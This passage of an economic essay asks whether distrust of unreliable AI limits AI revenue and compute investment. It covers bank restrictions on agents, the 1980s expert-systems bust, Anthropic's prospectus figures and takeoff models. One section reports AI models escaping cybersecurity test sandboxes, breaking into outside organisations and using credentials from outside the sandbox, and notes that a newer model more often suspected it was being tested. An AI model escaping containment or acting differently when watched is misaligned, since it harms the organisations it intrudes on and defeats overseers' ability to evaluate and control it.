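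Altman had little to gain by admitting that his customers were hesitating, which makes the remark more credible. But blaming data access also makes OpenAI's products look better than blaming their errors would. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, likewise attributed the hesitation to fear of agents acting unsafely rather than to a lack of capability, according to CRN Asia's *Cisco AI Summit 2026*. He also said that many companies had started AI trials without deciding what would count as success, a problem that better security wouldn't fix.

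Restrictions on agents are better evidence than remarks about them. In December 2025, the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers, in which an agent can act on web pages for the user, but this doesn't show how many companies did so. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that by October 2026, large American banks were keeping outside agents out of customers' accounts. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* adds that banks had detected agents entering accounts, or even attempting transactions, against the banks' policies.

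These blocks limit what developers can sell even to people who don't supply the banks. A customer may be willing to pay for an agent that moves her savings to the best account, but she can't use it if her bank blocks it. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, called letting in just any outside agent "too risky", according to Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*. Banks may also have a commercial reason to keep out software that helps customers leave.

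### Did the 2026 incidents change purchases?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. No outsider had hijacked the agents, so these weren't prompt injections. OpenAI said its models had fewer safeguards in the test than in its public products.

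Several American banks reacted by limiting how long their own agents could work and which systems they could reach, and by denying them access to passwords, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). Some were also testing ways to disconnect an agent quickly without interrupting work such as loan processing.

One of Reuters' unnamed sources said the Hugging Face incident had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest models. Reuters didn't mention any cancelled contracts or fall in spending, and it reported that all the major American banks use agents, including in payments and wealth management. The incidents clearly changed how some banks run agents, but this evidence doesn't show that they changed how much AI the banks buy.

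Developers have also responded. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weak sandbox and gave them tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1%. The newer model also suspected more often that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in real work.

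The banks' new limits could reduce a supplier's revenue even if no bank cancels its contract. If a bank that pays by the token halves how long its agents may run and doesn't start more of them, its supplier could lose about half the revenue from those agents.

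## Did unreliability end the expert-systems boom of the 1980s?

The banks that restricted their agents in 2026 kept buying AI, but many companies that eagerly bought AI systems in the 1980s gave most of them up within a few years. Several suppliers went bankrupt, and investors began avoiding anything called artificial intelligence. If unreliable systems caused this collapse, it is a precedent for distrust cutting off the money for better AI.

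### Rules and their gaps

Most of the excitement was about *expert systems*, programs that gave advice by applying rules that specialists supplied. National Bureau of Standards (1982) quotes Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the field, who defined an expert system as a program that uses knowledge and inference to solve problems hard enough to need a human expert. The knowledge included widely accepted facts and the rules of thumb that experts seldom discuss.

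Suppose a garage wanted an expert system for cars that won't start. It might begin with two rules:

1. If the engine doesn't turn over and the headlights are dim, charge the battery.
2. If the engine doesn't turn over and the headlights are bright, replace the starter motor.

A separate program, called an inference engine, asks the driver questions and applies the rule that fits. This works until a driver phones about an automatic car that won't start because its gear lever is in Drive. Automatic cars are designed this way for safety, and a mechanic would check the lever. But because the car's engine doesn't turn over and the headlights are bright, the system tells the driver to replace a working starter motor, without indicating that the diagnosis could be wrong.

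This weakness is called *brittleness*. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) describes it as unreliable results at or beyond the edge of what a system's rules cover. The garage can add a rule about gear levers, but it must also change the second rule so that the two don't conflict. Then somebody phones about a car that doesn't recognise its key, which the rules still don't cover. Even 20 yes-or-no questions allow more than a million combinations of answers, so nobody can check them all.

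Experts couldn't simply list their rules either. Stanford researchers found it "totally useless" to ask doctors for everything they knew, according to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*. They had to go through difficult cases with the doctors and ask them to justify each decision. The rules didn't cover situations that nobody had thought of.

### XCON, the famous success

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold VAX minicomputers made to order. A typical machine had about 90 components, and customers sometimes received one without the right cables. DEC tried and failed to write an ordinary program to check the orders, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. It then turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, whose expert system XCON went into use in 1980.

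By 1986, XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy. If that means the share of orders it got completely right, it got between 1,600 and 4,000 wrong. The shipping firm in the earlier example couldn't have used a system with 95% accuracy unchecked, because each wrong customs form cost $500. But DEC could often fix an error by sending a missing part, and its technicians had made many errors too.

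Middlesex University puts the savings at $25 million a year. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. DEC also sold computers and software for building expert systems, so it had a reason to make the savings look large.

XCON started with 480 rules and later had more than 2,500. DEC kept introducing new products, so somebody had to keep changing the rules. By 1989, 59 technical staff maintained the company's internal expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year, DEC was spending $5.9 million, or about 15% of the savings it claimed. That is a good return, but a company a tenth of DEC's size might save only $4 million a year, and if it needed half as many staff, maintenance would use up almost three-quarters of that.

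### MYCIN, which no hospital used

MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In one trial, eight specialists gave its treatment plans an acceptability rating of 65%. Plans from five members of Stanford's medical faculty scored between 42.5% and 62.5%.

Doctors never used MYCIN routinely. Its developers explain in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that they could have tested it on real patients with little extra work, but expected doctors to reject it for "mundane reasons". Most doctors were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, a doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that were already on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour.

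Two of the developers' infectious-disease experts were also leaving Stanford, and it was hard to get funding to extend a program that already worked. The developers stopped work on it in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made much of its advice out of date.

The same group then built ONCOCIN, which helped doctors give chemotherapy. A Stanford clinic began using it on a limited scale in May 1981. Using it took five to seven minutes and replaced a form that doctors would otherwise have filled in by hand. This supports the view that inconvenience kept MYCIN out of hospitals, though ONCOCIN also had an easier task, because written treatment plans already contained most of its rules.

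Still, MYCIN's reliability on a busy ward is unknown. The trial compared its advice with experts' advice on selected cases, and its developers had an interest in viewing its decisions favorably.

### Two markets that fell separately

AI researchers mostly wrote programs in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on ordinary computers. Two companies that grew out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold computers built to run it, and Texas Instruments and Xerox soon competed with them. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) gives the market for these machines as $85 million in 1985 and $200 million in 1986. The two figures come from different sources, so the growth is only approximate. Symbolics had 58% of the market in 1986.

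The market collapsed soon afterwards. The price of a Symbolics machine dropped from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy in 1987, Texas Instruments stopped selling its machine in 1991, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

Sales of expert-system software were still growing at the end of the decade. The table shows estimates from Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) of what American suppliers earned from tools for building expert systems.

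| Type of tool | 1988 | 1989 | 1990, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tools for personal computers | $11m | $6.5m | $6.5m |
| Mid-sized tools | $22.5m | $23.5m | $30m |
| Mainframe tools | $11m | $22m | $40m |
| Tools written in Lisp | $20m | $22.5m | $20m |
| Tools for one kind of problem | $3m | $6m | $12m |
| Total | $67.5m | $80.5m | $108.5m |

These estimates are rough and leave out consulting and systems that companies built for themselves. Elsewhere in the same newsletter, the 1989 figure for mid-sized tools is about $30 million, and the research firm Ovum's estimates for the market were about twice as high. Cutter Information Corp. also reported that customers had been growing more confident for three years, and announced that "the AI winter is over".

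The announcement was premature. In 1986, forecasts for the whole AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion. Phillips puts actual revenue at around $400 million, which presumably includes hardware and services. The expert-systems industry largely disappeared during the 1990s.

### What became of the early systems?

*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) used a telephone survey to follow up on commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were still thriving. That is roughly the share that would remain if companies gave up a fifth of their surviving systems every year.

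Companies gave up their expert systems mainly because users never accepted them, the developers left, nobody managed the change from building a system to maintaining it, or the company's priorities shifted. Failure to meet technical or economic goals was generally not the reason.

This survey is the best direct evidence against the idea that errors ended the boom, but it has weaknesses. Systems that failed their first tests probably never got into the catalogue, so the survey would have missed the least reliable ones. People who had worked on a system may also have preferred to blame management. Companies abandon ordinary software too, so it is hard to say how unusual a loss of two-thirds in five years was.

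Other evidence on use is mixed. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, many of which cut tasks from days to hours or less, but companies seldom publish their failures. A later survey of British organisations, *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, found that expert systems were used very little, and mostly in routine roles.

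### Which explanation fits best?

Cheaper general-purpose computers explain most of the collapse of the Lisp machine market. Tom Knight, who helped design the original machine at MIT, told Phillips that a Symbolics computer was much better than its rival from Sun but cost twice as much. As ordinary computers got faster, fewer customers would pay the difference. More reliable expert systems wouldn't have changed this, because customers could have run them on the cheaper machines too.

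Cuts in public funding also hurt AI companies. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had paid for much of the work that sustained them, but it began cutting back in the late 1980s because of general budget cuts and disappointing results. At the end of 1987, it abandoned its main self-driving vehicle project. Unreliability therefore contributed to the loss of public money.

Expert-system software didn't work well with companies' existing systems. A program written in Lisp couldn't easily use a company's databases, and few corporate programmers knew the language. The growth in mainframe tools suggests that customers still wanted expert systems if they could run them alongside their other software.

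Some of the technique survived under other names, so revenue fell less than the disappearance of the expert-systems label suggests. Senator notes that Oracle and other database suppliers added rule processing to their products. i2 Technologies, which Phillips calls a modern-day expert-systems company, sold software for planning factory production and had revenue of $362 million in 1998. Adjusted for inflation, that is still more than three times the combined 1989 revenue of all the American tool suppliers in the table.

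The cost of maintenance at least partly explains why so many companies abandoned systems that worked, which absorption does not. Communications of the ACM argues that companies bought software to automate expertise, then found they had to hire new experts to maintain it. Software Memories' *AI memories* also blames the industry's failure partly on the difficulty of debugging and maintaining rules. By contrast, relational databases, which came out of research labs at about the same time as expert systems, became standard in business.

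Much of this cost came from brittleness. A company can correct each wrong answer by adding a rule, so an unreliable system may appear in its accounts as a high maintenance cost. Losing a developer, one of the problems in Gill's survey, would also have mattered less if the systems had needed less repair.

For software, the evidence favours the cost of building and maintaining narrow systems as the main cause of the boom's end. Brittleness raised that cost, but few of the systems in Gill's survey seem to have failed because users encountered too many errors. Senator gives more weight to technical limits, including the systems' lack of common sense and inability to learn. His account better explains why the industry didn't recover, but Gill's is more useful for understanding why particular companies stopped using their systems.

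### How much carries over to today's AI?

Each new use of an expert system needed its own interviews, rules and maintenance staff. XCON's thousands of rules about computer parts, for example, could not help anyone choose an antibiotic. Suppliers had hoped to sell finished software but, as Phillips describes, ended up doing a lot of consulting, where revenue grows only as fast as a company can hire. Sales to one customer did little to improve the next customer's system, so the reinvestment loop was weak even while sales were rising.

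A language model is much broader than an expert system. If someone asks a chatbot why an automatic car won't start, it will probably mention the gear lever, although nobody wrote a rule about it. It can still fail in unusual situations, as self-driving cars do, but its developer can improve thousands of uses at once by releasing a better model. Customers may still have to pay, for each use, for tests, checks and connections to their own software. If those costs stay high, the economics of AI agents will look more like those of expert systems.

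Expert systems also improved slowly, because people had to write each rule. The length of the tasks AI can complete, which METR calls its time horizon, has recently been doubling every few months. Fast progress makes it less likely that today's errors will limit sales for long, though it can also give customers a reason to wait. When Symbolics started selling its next computer before it was ready, customers stopped ordering the current one.

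Senator cites estimates that investment in AI was about $1 billion a year in the mid-1980s and that corporate investment in AI was more than $252 billion in 2024. Some individual AI developers now sell more than $20 billion a year, at least 50 times the revenue of the whole AI industry around 1990. But high revenue alone doesn't protect an industry whose investors expect even more. The industry's $400 million of revenue around 1990 might have looked like a respectable start if forecasters hadn't promised billions.

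## Does AI revenue pay for AI compute?

The AI industry earns far more today than it did in the 1980s. Anthropic alone earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the *prospectus* it filed on 26 October. A prospectus is the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, and Anthropic's is the best evidence so far of how much of a developer's compute its customers pay for.

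The table shows Anthropic's revenue and compute costs. The last two rows are estimates from *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16bn | $16.29bn |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33bn | $8.95bn |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02bn | $2.38bn |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12bn | $0.64bn |
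| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20bn | $5.93bn |

Anthropic's compute costs were about twice its revenue in early 2025 and 55% of its revenue a year later. In 2025 as a whole, it spent $7.3 billion on compute and earned $4.6 billion in revenue, so investors had to cover the difference. In the first half of 2026, revenue covered all of its compute costs. After the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing, Anthropic had about $10.7 billion left, well above what it spent on compute for training and research. It still had an operating loss of $693 million after paying for that compute, salaries and other costs.

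### Sales, shares and loans

A developer can pay for compute with revenue from sales, money raised by selling shares, or money borrowed against payments it promises to make later. Losing customers affects each source of funding differently.

Sales are the most direct source of money for compute, but revenue can quickly fall behind compute costs. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue grew 47% to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after growing 144% in the second. The commentator thezvi blames the slowdown on less popular models, a strong rival from OpenAI and the data-retention terms for Claude Fable. Compute costs grew faster than revenue. The nine-month increase reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) implies that they reached about $9.8 billion in the third quarter, 77% more than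 in the second.

About half of that bill, $5.0 billion, was for compute that Anthropic rented at short notice. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) quotes the company as saying that such compute costs "significantly more" than compute under long contracts. This expense and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations together pushed Anthropic from an operating profit into a loss.

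Selling shares has given Anthropic far more money than it has needed so far. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. In November it raised another $107.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Of this, $81.3 billion came from the largest public offering on record and $26 billion from a private sale to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC.

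Share prices depend on the growth investors expect, so a loss of sales can cause a proportionally larger fall in the share price. Suppose investors value a company on its revenue three years from now and expect revenue to double every year. If a weak quarter makes them expect 80% annual growth instead, the revenue they expect in three years falls by 27%, and so does the share price. But share prices also move for other reasons. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened the next day at $111.50, although its revenue hadn't changed.

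Borrowing lets a developer build before it has either the sales or the cash. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines a $50 billion building plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Investors have since committed nearly the whole amount as debt: $34.5 billion for Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and $15.2 billion for five data centres. The loan for the chips works like this:

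1. A company that exists only for this deal borrows the money, mainly from investment funds and banks.
2. It buys the chips in stages and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loan with interest.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. It then covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

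Broadcom has a reason to take this risk because it profits when developers use more TPUs. Lenders charge 5.75% on $24 billion, the largest part of the debt that Broadcom backs, and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. On the $24 billion, the difference would come to $660 million a year, though part of it exists because the lenders charging the lower rate also get their money back first. Similarly, Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack, the company that rents the data centres on Anthropic's behalf, stops paying.

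Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Anthropic's case supports this well, since much of the lending came before its revenue rose sharply. But the lenders and their backers were counting on future sales. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years at an average interest rate of 6% costs about $8.2 billion a year. That was nearly all of Anthropic's revenue when it announced the plan, and is about 12% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. If sales had not grown, Anthropic would have struggled to pay, and suppliers would have been slower to back the next loan.

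### How much has Anthropic promised to spend?

Anthropic left the total for its contracts blank in its October filing, so journalists added them up and got different totals. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* gives a figure that Reuters took from a confidential draft in September. Tom's Hardware went through the public version contract by contract. Rijo reports the total that Anthropic supplied in November.

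| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $518 billion | Deals with six partners in the September draft |
| About $637 billion | The seven largest contracts with stated amounts in the October filing |
| $782–807 billion | Those contracts, a deal with AMD, and an estimated $125–150 billion for more TPUs from 2028 |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total in November |

Totals of "over $600 billion" probably leave out the AMD deal and the later TPUs, for which Anthropic has no fixed dollar commitment. They also mix minimum payments with maximum ones. Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion even if it never uses the chips. The $120.5 billion for chips from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is the most Anthropic could pay, and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after the first months of 2027.

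Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that the total had reached $900.9 billion by the time of the share sale, with about half due by the end of 2030. That half comes to about $106 billion a year. To keep compute at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need average sales of about $190 billion a year, compared with $68 billion at the third quarter's pace. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) also calculates that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

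In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of sales under contract that it had not yet delivered, little more than 1% of what it has promised to pay suppliers. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

So far, customers have mostly chosen to buy more. In September, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. But two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), so a bad incident at one large customer could cost Anthropic more revenue than a slight fall in trust among all its customers.

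### What Anthropic tells investors about errors and trust

Anthropic's prospectus lists 88 risks over 93 pages. The first warning is that its models have acted in unintended ways and may do so again, including by doing harm that nobody asked for. Agents might delete data or complete payments "before effective intervention is possible", according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. Anthropic also says that its models broke into other organisations' systems and that one model read a person's private information.

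Anthropic warns that hackers or its own employees could steal users' data. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also describes the company's concern that models which help build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". In several places, the company links such failures to its reputation and sales.

These warnings show that Anthropic takes the trust argument seriously, but they aren't evidence that it has lost many customers. Companies that sell shares routinely list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Caution can also reduce revenue. Anthropic estimates in the prospectus that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and stricter checks on users would remove some of those sales.

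Anthropic's description of its own market is stronger evidence. The company writes that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it can serve. If that is right, a bit more trust in early 2026 would mostly have added to unmet demand. The third quarter fits this less well, because price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million. A company that can't meet demand has little reason to cut prices unless its costs are falling or it fears losing customers to a rival.

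### OpenAI and the large technology companies

OpenAI depends more on investors than Anthropic does. Its annualized revenue had passed $25 billion by February 2026, but Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter, when Anthropic made its first operating profit. OpenAI has also postponed its share listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

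In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. The Anthropic estimate fits the prospectus, in which compute costs over nine months were 4.3 times those of a year earlier. OpenAI increased its spending while making large losses, so investors can keep a developer's compute growing for some time when sales don't cover its costs.

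Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta own much of the world's AI compute, and they pay for it largely with profits from advertising, shopping and business software. If every chatbot subscriber cancelled, airlines would still pay Google to advertise to people searching for flights. These companies can therefore keep building data centres through a bad year for AI sales.

They have less room to do so than they used to, because their capital spending is nearing their *operating cash flow*, the cash a business brings in before it pays for new buildings and equipment. A company with an operating cash flow of $200 billion that invests $80 billion a year can easily absorb a $20 billion shortfall in AI sales. If it invested $195 billion instead, it would have to borrow, use up savings or build less.

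Amazon, Google and Microsoft also get some of their sales from AI developers. Anthropic has promised them more than $270 billion over the next decade, and Alphabet and Microsoft bought some of the shares that it sold in November. In good years, such deals bring in money quickly for everyone involved. But if Anthropic's customers left, its suppliers could lose both a buyer and the value of their Anthropic shares.

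### Is money what limits compute?

At the end of September, Anthropic had enough cash and short-term investments to cover its next twelve months of commitments, $69.8 billion, almost twice over. It also said it had more demand than it could serve. It paid more than the usual price for short-term compute, which suggests that the supply of compute limited it more than money did.

Several things limit the supply:

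- **Chips.** Anthropic relies on advanced chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and a new chip factory takes years to build.
- **Memory.** AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it.
- **Power.** A data centre needs a large grid connection, which can take longer to get than the building. In June 2026, the American energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports.

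A shortage of any of these inputs raises the price of working compute, since chips, for example, are useless without electricity. Anthropic's accounts therefore don't show which is scarcest.

When nobody can supply more compute, extra revenue only changes who gets it. Imagine that developers rent 100,000 chips for $1 an hour each and that no more are available this year. One developer rents 10,000 of them. Its sales go well, so it raises its budget by 50%, which raises total spending by 5% and the price to $1.05. The successful developer now gets about 14,300 chips, while the others drop from 90,000 to 85,700. Its compute has grown by 43%, and the industry's hasn't grown at all. (AI progress could still speed up a little if the successful developer uses the chips better.)

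Usually a higher price brings out some extra supply. If a 1% higher price leads suppliers to provide e% more compute, then 1% more spending buys the industry about

e/(1 + e) %

more compute, and the rest goes into higher prices. If e is 0.2, as it might be within a year, the industry gets 0.17% more. If e is 3, which is more plausible once companies have had time to build factories and power stations, it gets 0.75% more.

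Anthropic's spending on compute may have grown much faster than the amount of compute it bought in the third quarter. Its bill rose 77% from the second quarter, but it would have received only about 32% more compute if short-term compute cost twice as much per unit as the rest and it had bought no short-term compute in the second quarter.

### A range for pass-through

From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold and its compute costs grew 3.8-fold. That looks like a pass-through of about 0.5 (ln 3.8/ln 14), meaning compute spending rose about 0.5% for each 1% rise in revenue. The same calculation for the second and third quarters of 2026 gives about 1.5.

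Neither number is a good estimate. Anthropic generally buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so its compute bill in any quarter largely reflects earlier sales forecasts. Revenue and compute also affect each other, because a company with customers waiting can sell more as soon as it has more compute.

Contracts and cash are a better guide to what would happen in the first year. If Anthropic unexpectedly lost 1% of its sales, it would still owe most of its suppliers the same amount and could easily pay them. In 2027 it could stop renting SpaceXAI's chips, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. But while compute is scarce, someone else would probably rent them, or SpaceXAI would use them itself.

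Unexpected extra sales have a slightly larger effect, because serving new customers takes chips. Serving paying customers used about 27% of Anthropic's compute budget in the first half of 2026. An extra 1% of sales would raise its compute bill by about 0.27%, or 0.54% if short-term compute costs twice as much. If the company couldn't rent more compute, it would take chips from research, and the bill wouldn't rise at all. This suggests a first-year pass-through of between 0 and 0.5, probably in the lower half of that range. Little of the extra compute would go to research.

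Over three to five years, a developer can renegotiate or replace many of its contracts, and investors have time to see whether its sales justify more spending. Pass-through is 1 if the developer always spends the same share of revenue on compute, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. It is higher if weak sales also scare off shareholders and lenders, and lower if compute's share of revenue keeps falling as the company grows. For a developer with no other business, 0.7 to 1.2 is a reasonable range.

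The pass-through should be lower for the whole industry, because the large technology companies have other income. If half of all compute spending follows AI revenue one for one and the other half has a pass-through of 0.2, the average is 0.6. The true shares are uncertain, so the range has to be wide. The last row of the table uses the formula for supply, with e at 0.2 in the first year and 3 later.

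| Effect of 1% more AI revenue | First year | After three to five years |
|---|---|---|
| One developer's compute spending | 0–0.5% | 0.7–1.2% |
| The industry's compute spending | 0–0.3% | 0.4–0.9% |
| The industry's amount of compute | Below 0.1% | 0.3–0.7% |

These ranges are judgments, and the long-run ones depend heavily on how fast suppliers can expand. They would also rise if the large technology companies used up their operating cash flow and had to borrow most of what they invest, because their lenders would then look at AI sales too.

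## How do takeoff models treat adoption and revenue?

Four prominent takeoff models all leave out customers who hold back from buying AI because it makes errors. As they stand, the models therefore can't show how much sooner AI would improve if customers trusted it more and bought more of it. They differ in where the money for compute comes from, and therefore in where one could add such customers.

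### Davidson's model: investment grows at assumed rates

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asks how long it will take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate 100%. He predicted about three years, according to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*.

In the model, an AI system's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. More capable systems take over more tasks, including tasks in AI research, which speeds up work on algorithms and chips.

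In Davidson's model, investment grows at assumed rates, which rise once enough companies and governments "wake up" to AI's potential. The model doesn't include investors who weigh costs against future profits. In an online discussion of the report, Davidson called this a significant weakness. He added that takeoff could be slower if AI firms failed to capture the value they create and couldn't raise the money for training runs much above, say, $5 billion.

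Distrust could have that effect. A user of the model could represent distrust by slowing the growth of investment, capping investment or delaying the wake-up, but would have to choose the size of the change by hand.

The model also assumes no lag between developing AI and deploying it. In its median results, five years before full automation, world output is already doubling every 8.4 years, or growing about 8.6% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent history. If customers were cautious about adopting AI, this faster growth would start later.

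### GATE: a planner invests in advance

In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an imaginary planner runs the world economy and divides output between consumption and investment in chips, research on chips and software, and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner chooses the split that makes people's consumption over all future years as valuable as possible.

The accompanying paper, also called *GATE* (2025), links compute to automation. Between the point where automation takes off and the point where it is complete, the share of tasks that AI can do is

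f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (1 − log₁₀(T/C)/Δ)

where f₀ is the share at the start, C is the compute behind the best model (adjusted for better algorithms and longer reasoning), and T is the amount needed to automate everything. Δ is the number of tenfold increases in compute between the two points. If f₀ is 10% and Δ is 5, each tenfold increase automates another 18% of tasks.

The world's output is then

Y = A × L^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

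where A is a fixed level of technology, K is ordinary capital and F is land and anything else in fixed supply. The exponents set how much each input matters. L combines the labour on all tasks:

L = (average of nᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here nᵢ is the number of workers on task i, counting both people and "digital workers", and ρ is negative, which means that tasks with few workers hold back the rest.

Suppose ρ is −1, and AI does half of all tasks with 100 digital workers for each person who used to do them. Those people move to the other half. Effective labour, L, rises 3.9-fold, and even unlimited digital workers would only quadruple it. If customers trust AI with only 40% of tasks, L rises only 2.7-fold. Withholding a fifth of the tasks that AI could do therefore reduces effective labour by 30%, because people have to spread themselves over more tasks.

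Part of the output pays for new chips, which cost more when the planner wants them quickly. If new chips each year amount to x times the existing stock, the planner has to spend

((1 + ax)^χ − 1)/(χa)

times what the existing stock would cost at normal prices. The parameter a sets how soon the extra costs appear, and χ sets how steeply they rise. With a at one year and χ at 3, adding as many chips as already exist costs 2.3 times the value of the stock, and adding three times as many costs 21 times its value. Tripling the number of new chips therefore costs nine times as much. At the faster pace, 1% more spending buys only about 0.44% more new chips. This is within the range that the simpler supply formula gave earlier.

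In GATE, higher output pays for more compute, but the model doesn't include revenue because it has no companies, customers or prices. Investment is instead set by a planner that looks very far ahead. With the default settings, it immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and advises against treating the results as precise predictions. Because its horizon is so long, the planner also wouldn't cut spending after a few bad quarters, as real investors might.

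Two optional settings in GATE resemble distrust. One, intended for research whose benefits spill over to competitors, shrinks the return on research spending. At a value of 5, each dollar counts as 20 cents. The other makes the planner unsure whether automation will stall before it reaches every task, which reduces or delays investment. *GATE* also mentions rules that restrict the automation of jobs such as lawyer and judge as a possible future addition, which would be closer to the evidence on courts and regulators.

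Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the GATE paper, wrote in *Comments from Ryan* that it shows better than earlier models how money from AI automation pays for new chip factories. His main objection was that GATE in effect leaves out AI that works faster or better than people. He also noted that it doesn't separate compute for research experiments from compute for training and everyday use. Another reviewer doubted that a single fixed ρ could describe how people and AI complement each other as AI improves, and suggested studying gaps between what the planner would invest and what real investors would. Customer distrust could be one cause of these gaps.

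### The AI Futures Model: revenue measures capability

The AI Futures Model forecasts when AI will automate coding and then AI research. Its first milestone is the *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters set compute growth as an input, so higher sales don't increase compute in the model.

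In the August 2026 update, the forecasters use revenue to measure capability instead. The leading developer's annualized revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters guess how much revenue a developer with an Automated Coder would have, and extrapolate the trend to that level.

A change in trust would distort this method's forecast. Suppose customers began to trust AI more and revenue doubled, although the models were no better. That would add 4.5 points on the yardstick (15 × log₁₀ 2), and at the current pace of 15 points a year, the forecast date for the Automated Coder would move more than three months earlier. The forecasters recognise that revenue also depends on other things, such as profit margins, and try to allow for this by judgment.

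Takeoff models give more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies than to adoption or revenue. This speedup doesn't depend on customers. One forecaster estimates that AI now doubles programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that a 20-fold speedup would mark the Automated Coder milestone. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which would take about 21 months.

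All of these forecasts assume that AI companies move as fast as is technically feasible. This assumption excludes delays imposed by governments and leaves little room for delays caused by hesitant customers.

### Cunningham's model: revenue inside the loop

Cunningham and colleagues come closest to modelling the argument that trust limits AI's growth. One version of their model runs from capability to output and from output to compute and data, and output can mean either world GDP or one company's revenue. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without outside help, such as more researchers. Simplified, the condition is

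core loop + economic loops > 1

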